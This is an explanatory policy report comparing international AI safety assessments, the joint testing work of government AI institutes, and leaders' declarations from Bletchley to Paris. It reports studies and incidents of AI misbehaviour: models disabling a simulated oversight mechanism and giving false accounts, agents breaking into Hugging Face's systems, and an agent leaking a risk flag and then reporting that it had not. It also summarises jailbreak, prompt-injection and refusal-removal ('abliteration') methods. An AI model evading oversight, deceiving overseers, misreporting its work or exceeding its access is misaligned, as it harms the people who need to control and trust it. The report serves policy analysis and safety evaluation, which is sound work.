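Loss of control is a good subject for comparing the two assessments because the Safety Report has a full section on it and the UN panel has written about it twice.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Preliminary Report, July 2026 | UN brief, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No separate definition | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system |
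| Assessment of the danger | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving | The risk grows significantly as agents gain autonomy, and current oversight cannot manage it adequately | The main risk factors came together in a real incident |
| Confidence | Reports wide disagreement among experts | Gives no scientific guarantee that agents will obey instructions | Makes no prediction of severe loss of control |
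| Main evidence | Laboratory experiments and tests of separate abilities | Short passages with few citations | One incident, together with wider research |

Bengio and colleagues examine the evidence for three things an AI system would need before people could lose control of it: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and later gave false accounts of what they had done. However, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves. When models showed worrying behaviour, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers detected it.

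They also explain how an unwanted tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This shows why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a system will behave in new situations, though it doesn't prove that a more capable system would resist being switched off.

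The UN's Preliminary Report is more alarming and less well documented than the Safety Report. Its main passage on loss of control cites no source. Elsewhere, the panel states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, and cites a 2015 paper on corrigibility. That paper helped define the problem but cannot show what methods existed in 2026. The statement is probably correct, since the Safety Report reaches a similar view after reviewing much more research. The panel also has a mandate to record scientific disagreement, but its passage on loss of control does not mention the experts who think such scenarios implausible.

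In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the September brief, quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the three factors from the Safety Report.

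The incident was not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped the agents. It could be one under the UN brief's definition, which requires only that people be unable to constrain a system *reliably*, even if they succeed once. Two officials who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether AI had already escaped control if they used different definitions.

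The UN panel offers two explanations of the breach. One is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case better-secured test environments would do much to prevent a repeat. The other, which worries the panel more, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The training itself would then have to change, because agents that understand a safeguard may find a way around it. A single incident cannot show how often this happens, but the panel notes that researchers had observed misaligned goals before.

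### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which receives the panel's annual reports, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the report's launch, Guterres said the meeting would "begin to turn science into shared action", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

Governments had only five days to study the report between its launch and the meeting. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, so delegates could at least question the authors. But ministries without AI specialists, which most need a shared assessment, had little time to examine the findings or prepare a position.

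Under the resolution, the Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text that governments negotiate or sign. This makes it easier for rival governments to attend and speak freely, but the summary doesn't commit anyone to a test, a standard or a research budget. In Bridgetown, four months after the Geneva meeting, Guterres was still asking governments for comparable assessments and common terms, so the meeting had evidently settled neither.

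Governments can also influence which questions the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studies, although they cannot dictate its answers. The panel says it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to accept new tasks from member states. Its next annual report is due to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### What the UN panel gains and loses without government approval

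The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more say over the final text. Its scientists write long assessments over several years, and delegates from member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates can change the wording if the authors agree that it still matches the underlying chapters.

This procedure is slow, and it can remove inconvenient material. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments cut figures from an IPCC summary that showed countries' emissions grouped by income, because some feared that others would use the grouping against them in climate negotiations. The longer report kept the analysis. But governments find an approved summary hard to dismiss later, because their own delegates approved every sentence.

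The General Assembly appoints the members of the AI panel but does not approve what they write. The panel could therefore publish its first report about four months after it first met, and comment on the Hugging Face breach by 21 September. It could also include findings that some governments would have had a strong reason to oppose in a line-by-line negotiation. For example, the report cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably.

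Governments do not approve the panel's report line by line, so they are less committed to its findings. A minister who dislikes a finding can treat it as the opinion of 40 individuals, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they decline if they lose the balance between the two. For AI, the panel's speed is probably worth more than line-by-line approval, since a summary that took years to negotiate would describe systems few people still used.

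A text drafted without governments is not necessarily neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. He finds a similar shift in official definitions since 2019 and fears that policies based on them will obscure who is responsible. His criticism of the definition is fair, but the panel's report does assign responsibility elsewhere. It notes that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

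### The American objection

When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. But the panel, which has two American members, has no power over companies or governments, and its mandate rules out policy prescriptions. Even if it did recommend a law, the General Assembly could not make that law binding on the United States.

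That reply is mostly right, but the Preliminary Report weakens it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. These suggestions are mild, but a government that suspects the UN of wanting a larger role in AI will notice that a UN panel has spoken well of UN proposals.

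The objection has practical consequences because so many frontier developers are American. The panel found that 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. Without Washington's support, the panel can still assess published research, but it would have much more difficulty getting confidential test results from American companies. Access is less of a problem for the Safety Report, even though it has no US nominee, because several of those companies review its drafts.

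### Whether one report would be enough

Critics of the arrangement can point to other overlaps besides the shared chair. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, are also members of the UN panel, and the UN nominated someone to the Safety Report's advisory panel. The Preliminary Report cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, the weakness of outside testing, and alignment. Reviewing the same studies twice takes time that experts could spend on research, and officials then have to work out whether a difference in wording reflects a difference in evidence.

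The two reports serve different readers. The Safety Report explains much more fully why tests of AI agents are unreliable, while the UN panel's report is more useful to an official deciding whether to put chatbots in schools or whether a health service can trust machine translation. The panel also includes experts from countries such as Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, which did not nominate advisers to the Safety Report. Their governments may be more willing to use an assessment they helped to commission through the General Assembly.

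A second review can also catch the first one's mistakes, but only if it is reasonably independent. When the Preliminary Report repeats a conclusion and cites the Safety Report for it, this adds almost no evidence. The economic findings are more independent because the panel cites the American and Danish employment studies directly, and readers can check them.

The division of labour is already becoming less clear. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report so that the UN panel could cover broader concerns, but the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, one of the Safety Report's central subjects. The panel had good reason to do so, because the breach happened months after the Safety Report's February edition and governments wanted an explanation. The two teams could avoid much of the duplication if they used the same definition of loss of control and agreed in advance which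 would investigate the next serious incident.

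## Joint model testing by the network of AI safety institutes

The Safety Report and the UN panel mostly review tests that others have run. Since late 2024, government institutes from nine countries and the EU have been running tests together, which the Singapore Consensus later listed among its priorities. So far they have learned more about how to test models than about how dangerous any particular model is, as they largely intended.

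### How the network began and lost the word "safety"

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, governments agreed on a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement at its launch in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

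In early December 2025, members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. The trade press noted that the new name omitted "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator.

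The official reasons do not explain why the network removed "safety" from its name, but two of its largest members had already dropped the word from theirs. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network's new name does describe the joint work accurately. Even before the change, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned readers not to take its results as a sign that a model was safe to release.

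### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to see whether three competent teams would get the same result. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, though they knew that some were probably too easy for the best models.

The three teams' results differed at first. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team reported 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain's 94.8 and the American team 96.4, although the Singaporeans and Americans had shown the model the same eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams then compared code and transcripts. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software extracted the final answer from its text in different ways. After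 they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams used different prompts on purpose.

| Institute | Examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

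F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer is "10th century" and the model writes "early 10th century", its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), or 0.8. Asking the model for the shortest possible answer could therefore raise its score without improving its reading.

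The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, far more than their margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3. If a regulator required a score of 80, the same model would pass in Washington and fail in London and Singapore. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is unclear from the scores how much each contributed. None of the three scores is wrong, since basic prompts are closer to what an ordinary user might try and careful prompting gives a better idea of what a model can do at its best. Careful prompting matters more when testing for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will also experiment with prompts.

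### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, which the network summarised in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore and Japan led the language tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A third language model graded the answers, and human annotators then reviewed them.

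*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. It does not disclose which model received which score. Both models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with only about half of at least one model's answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

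The automated grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a named man's hair and asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The grader accepted this, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

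Japan's figures show how much the choice of grader can matter. The automated grader found 41 of one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts unacceptable, while human annotators rejected the same 41 and another 40. The share of acceptable answers was therefore about 90 per cent with automated grading and 80 per cent with human grading. Japan's annotators could see the automated grades, so their own grades were not fully independent.

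Translation caused other problems. Canada's team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything illegal, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. In one set of Japanese tests, 62 per cent of the answers came back in English.

The exercise also included cybersecurity tests. Applying a lesson from the first exercise, the members agreed on the prompts in advance, which saved them time when they reviewed the results.

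### Agents, tools and faulty tests

In July 2025 the network published its third and largest exercise, on AI agents. The United States was not among the nine participants, although the cybersecurity testers used software from its institute. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, or if it completed a harmless one without leaking data or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file. The two agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the time on average. These rates reflect limited skill as well as unsafe behaviour, because on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of harmless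 tasks.

An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. Canada's testers found that hidden instructions were less effective in Farsi than in English, probably because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The testers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Translation was harder than before because agents' tools are pieces of code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. Automated graders also did worse than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one grader's judgements differed from human ones in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study that found a similar problem, in which models' consistency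 across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The British institute led the cybersecurity tests, in which two open-weight models attempted 119 hacking puzzles ten times each. The testers changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The number of attempts mattered more. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles in only some of its attempts, so its score would depend heavily on how many attempts a tester allowed. The fraud and leakage results came from one run per model and language.

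Some of the tests were faulty. The instructions for one puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves about which model did worse when its output was more random, naming one in the analysis and the other in the summary.

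### Twelve routine tasks in Singapore and Korea

Singapore and South Korea then ran their own test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026), published in June, gives the full results. Each institute wrote six tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing a refund, booking a flight and writing a public help page. Each then built its own testing system and ran all twelve tasks ten times with each of three unnamed models, making 720 runs between them. A fourth model played the user and graded the results.

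In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting between two companies and send everyone a summary of the previous one. The notes from that earlier meeting included a reminder, meant only for the agent's own side, to consider suing the other company. An agent could invite the right people at the right time and still attach the complete notes. Graders therefore scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. They checked whether the agent failed to recognise sensitive data, sent it to the wrong people, broke company policy, used more data than necessary, or opened records outside the task.

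The table gives the percentage of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B (closed) | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C (open-weight) | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Across the models and sets of tasks, the agents met 74 to 94 per cent of the criteria for correctness and 80 to 100 per cent of those for safety. But a single leaked password can cause harm, so the stricter measure in the table is more relevant to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

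The clearest example of an agent doing its job but mishandling data came from a task about a delayed delivery. A pushy customer asked about the order and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. Model B met all the safety criteria but was slightly less correct. A test that measured only task completion would have ranked models A and C above model B.

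An agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. In the refund task, one agent noted that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag, told the customer anyway, and then reported that it had not. In the flight task, another agent said a payment had succeeded without seeing that it had, and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. Testers could detect this only by checking each message and action.

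Agents that fail early can also look safe, because an agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues excluded safety criteria that an agent had not reached and counted them separately. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, model C did not reach 19.1 per cent of its safety criteria.

The two institutes' results for model B on Singapore's tasks differ by 23 points, almost entirely because of correctness. The model was fully safe in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea, but fully correct in only 35 runs in Singapore and 21 in Korea. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the institutes had also connected the tools and the simulated user differently.

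On Korea's tasks, much of the smaller gap comes from how the two institutes counted runs. Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its step limit, while Korea had no such runs. If those 17 count as failures, model B's score in Singapore falls from 36.4 to 33.3 per cent, close to Korea's 31.7, and model A scores exactly 20 per cent at both institutes. The models also rank in the same order at both institutes on each set of tasks. A buyer choosing between these models could rely on the ranking more than on the percentages.

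Automated grading worked much better here than in the network's third exercise. In a sample of runs, the grader agreed with people on 99.3 per cent of criteria in Singapore and 95.6 per cent in Korea, probably because the institutes asked the grader factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password-like key, instead of whether it contained anything "sensitive". The simulated user was less reliable. In about 5 per cent of Singapore's runs it began to act as an assistant, and in one Korean task it invented a confirmation for a flight that the agent could not verify.

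### The 2026 red-teaming challenge

In January 2026, Singapore invited more than 80 experts from partner institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries to a red teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had three hours to try to extract secrets from simulated AI applications, with seven challenges in English and the same seven in a regional language. The network sent observers.

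IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four kinds of attack. Attacks that exploited how a model breaks text into pieces succeeded 22 per cent of the time in English and 53 per cent in regional languages. Those that exploited gaps in a model's understanding of a language succeeded 48 per cent of the time in English and 59 per cent in regional languages. Requests disguised as technical tasks worked about equally well in both, while appeals to authority or social norms worked better in English, at 38 per cent against 26. IMDA's conclusion that regional languages are more vulnerable to most attacks therefore rests mainly on the first two kinds.

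In one extreme case reported by IMDA (2026), testers needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to succeed in English, but a single simple question worked at once in Khmer. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because the organisers assigned each country one of two models. A high success rate could reflect a weak model or weak safeguards in the language.

### From joint tests to common guidance

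After the San Diego meeting, members agreed that evaluators should state their aims, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists unsettled questions, including which measurements to prioritise and how much to publish about tests for dangerous abilities. The network's own exercises do not fully meet the agreed standard. For example, outsiders cannot repeat the Singapore-Korea test exactly because they do not know which models the institutes used.

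Members planned to meet again at the India summit in February 2026, and met in Seoul in July alongside a major machine-learning conference. By then they had completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, settings and scoring rules, ways to draw out a model's abilities, and common bugs, which are the points on which the 2024 teams had differed. The network wrote it for third-party evaluators, but the signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 could also use it when publishing their non-sensitive findings.

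Three institutes published papers on the open questions. Singapore's explains how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of the model alone. Canada's argues for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France's recommends that evaluators with little money or time first identify what result would change a decision, and start with a quick test that shows whether a longer one is worthwhile. The network's next guidance will focus on agents.

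### Access, resources and politics

The joint exercises have mostly used models that anyone can download or access online. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation. The American and British institutes had Anthropic's cooperation for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but they ran "separate but complementary tests" and published only the American results on biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Soon afterwards, in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) pointed to Britain's apparent reluctance to make pre-release access compulsory and to doubts about the American institute's future.

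Access was still voluntary in the United States in August 2026, when the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Developers can therefore decline, and those with the most worrying models may have the most reason to. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful even when developers agree. The three scores for Llama illustrate the problem, since all three teams had complete access to the model.

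Staff and time are limited too. In the second exercise, some languages had few annotators, and in the third, the cybersecurity testers had time for only two alternative prompts. Sharing the work helps because small institutes can contribute knowledge that larger ones lack. For example, Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and graded the Kiswahili answers.

Changes in government policy have affected the network's two most experienced members. Britain's institute now focuses on security and crime and no longer works on bias, while the American one has been told to focus on national security and to resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The United States co-led the first exercise, contributed analysis to the second and missed the third, though it remains a member. Singapore has led most of the work on languages, which might have stalled if it had depended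 on the United States.

China has never been a member of the network, and Australia ran the separate Mandarin tests in the second exercise. Technical contact is still possible, since the Chinese organisation Concordia AI sent a team to the red-teaming challenge. But Chinese institutes do not take part in the joint debugging that brought Singapore's mathematics score into line with the others, so if Chinese and American testers reported different scores for the same model, they would have no established way to find out why.

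## Leaders' declarations from Bletchley to Bridgetown

The institutes' network grew out of a statement that governments agreed to in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul summit was the second of four where heads of government endorsed a declaration on AI. In autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, leaders issued three more texts within nine weeks.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

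Britain named the first meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and its declaration dealt mainly with frontier models. The participating countries promised to keep talking to one another and to continue researching the safety of these models. DailyAI's *UK government reveals the AI Safety Summit “Bletchley Declaration”* lists the United States, China, Kenya, Rwanda and Indonesia among the signatories. It does not list Norway or Finland, whose leaders started the Call for Control three years later, though the EU signed as a bloc.

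The leaders' declaration from Seoul came from a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which included the United States but not China. The leaders valued the summits as a forum for safety, innovation and inclusivity (Digital Watch, *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*), so safety was now one of three aims. The annex, which contained the statement of intent behind the institutes' network, mattered more in practice. Companies also made their own safety commitments in Seoul.

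France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a statement with nothing concrete about AI risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

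The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 drew the most signatures, with 86 countries, including the United States and China, calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI and instead pointed to several voluntary initiatives. Critics found it too generic to protect the public.

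The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to what a declaration will achieve. Ten countries and the EU started a testing programme in Seoul, while 86 countries in New Delhi agreed only on a few descriptive terms. The table compares six texts. For the two from autumn 2026, it uses the latest published signature counts.

| Text | Governments | United States | China | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
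| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Signed | Signed | Main subject |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | One of three aims |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 | Refused | Signed | Nothing concrete on risks |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed | General wording |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 32 and the European Commission (20 November) | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | Main subject |
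| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 (23 November) | Absent at launch | Absent at launch | Main subject |

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. It notes that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission, which fits the breach of Hugging Face that summer. It then makes three demands.

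They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help states verify compliance, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

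The first demand is ambiguous. The leaders call the tests "mandatory" but address the demand to companies, which cannot pass laws. A company could comply by requiring the tests in its own policy, which it can later rewrite. If the leaders meant a legal duty, their parliaments would have to create it, and the Call contains no promise to propose such a law. The Call also leaves open who decides which evaluators are qualified and what happens when a model fails.

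The proposed institution resembles the body that scientists at the Shanghai dialogue requested in July 2025. For example, if states agreed on a threshold for models that can break into a power company's network unaided, and a developer's tests showed that a model could do this, the institution would convene governments to decide on a response. However, the leaders have not proposed any thresholds and have only asked UN members to "explore" the institution.

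Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The Dutch government released the text a day later with 21 countries, and Global Issues reported that the total had reached 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

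*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the largest AI powers that had not signed the call. France's absence stood out because Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had joined. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not signing does not necessarily mean opposing the idea, and reported that France's minister for AI had not commented.

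Later events support this caution. Seven weeks after the launch, France hosted a meeting on the same subject, and the participants cited the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for their own text. According to Stanciuc, British prime minister Andy Burnham said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Both governments may have preferred to lead an initiative rather than join one.

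The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. That day, Guterres urged competitors in AI to cooperate and warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He added that people working on AI's front lines had warned that development was outpacing the understanding of its risks. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind all UN members. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could act on frontier models only with the consent of two governments that had not joined the Call for Control.

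### The Paris Call and its changing list of signatories

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the first day of the Paris Peace Forum. By his count, about 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration.

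The published lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. Government.nl's list has nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. On 20 November, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 17 states and 10 developers. In the latest count, reported by allAfrica, Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video message on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

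The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their home government did not, which they could not have done with a treaty between states. Neither early list includes a Chinese developer.

### Common tests and a public store of results

In the first of the three commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and test methods that keep pace with the models. They want the tests to focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. To make results more comparable, they point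 to the institutes' network, which has already shown how much scores depend on prompts and settings.

Besides publishing evaluation findings, the signatories promise to create a public repository. It could hold test results, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and instructions for red teaming. A ministry without its own testers could look up what others had found, and researchers could reuse existing methods instead of developing them again. The signatories did not decide who would run or fund the repository, or when it would open.

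They also limited publication to "non-sensitive" findings without specifying who decides what is sensitive. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, and two show that its model could help someone attack a power grid. If the developer withholds those two, readers will see eight reassuring results and no sign that anything is missing. Developers have good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret, but the signatories could still reduce the distortion by listing every test in the repository and marking the withheld results.

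### Accountability and the shutdown pledge

In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with independent evaluation and oversight by those authorities. This requires more in countries with demanding standards, and developers have nothing to comply with where the authorities have set none. Governments also recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

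Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with existing arrangements. Evaluators who already have access to a company can probably expect to keep it, but this wording does little for those the company has always refused.

The developers' most specific promise in the Paris Call is to have fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. If a developer found that a model still in training had begun to copy files to an outside server, the Paris Call would commit the company to having a way to halt the model. A rule that applied only to released products would not cover this case.

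The shutdown pledge does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism, so a company could have one and still leave a dangerous model running. The pledge's examples of a response include restrictions and pauses, which may not be enough against a model that is already working around its restrictions. The pledge also covers only operations within the developer's control. Mistral AI, a signatory, has released open-weight models and cannot switch off the copies that other people run.

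For open-weight models, the developers acknowledge that people can remove safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity behind a model's refusals. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not promise any particular measure. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more useful here because it reports how well various safeguards withstand retraining.

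### Warnings and whistleblowers

The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents and early signs of harm. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" to stop a failure in one place from spreading. They see value in classifying incidents consistently and in promptly reporting serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Companies could send these reports to governments or to one another, and governments could exchange them.

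Without a common classification, one government might record a case like the Hugging Face breach as an ordinary computer intrusion and another as a failure to control an AI agent. A search for control failures would then find it in only one country's records. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new system for such reports would help and what it might cover. This is weaker than the Call for Control, whose supporters want shared reporting of serious incidents and a possible international institution.

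Governments made one firm promise, which was to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could make the other promises easier to check, because an engineer may know that a shutdown mechanism does not work long before an outside evaluator finds out. The protection will depend on each country's laws, and the US government has not made this promise, so an engineer in California cannot count on it.

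### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French AI safety group CeSIA has criticized the agreement, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk. The text supports the criticism. It contains no threshold above which a developer must stop, no deadline, no penalty, and no body that checks whether signatories keep their word. Each developer decides when a risk is serious enough to act on. If two companies found the same dangerous ability in their models, one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking the agreement.

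There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary terms anyway. A binding treaty would take years to negotiate and would cover the United States or China only if they joined. Voluntary terms let companies sign directly, and governments sometimes accept firmer language when it does not bind them, as UNESCO's members did in 2021.

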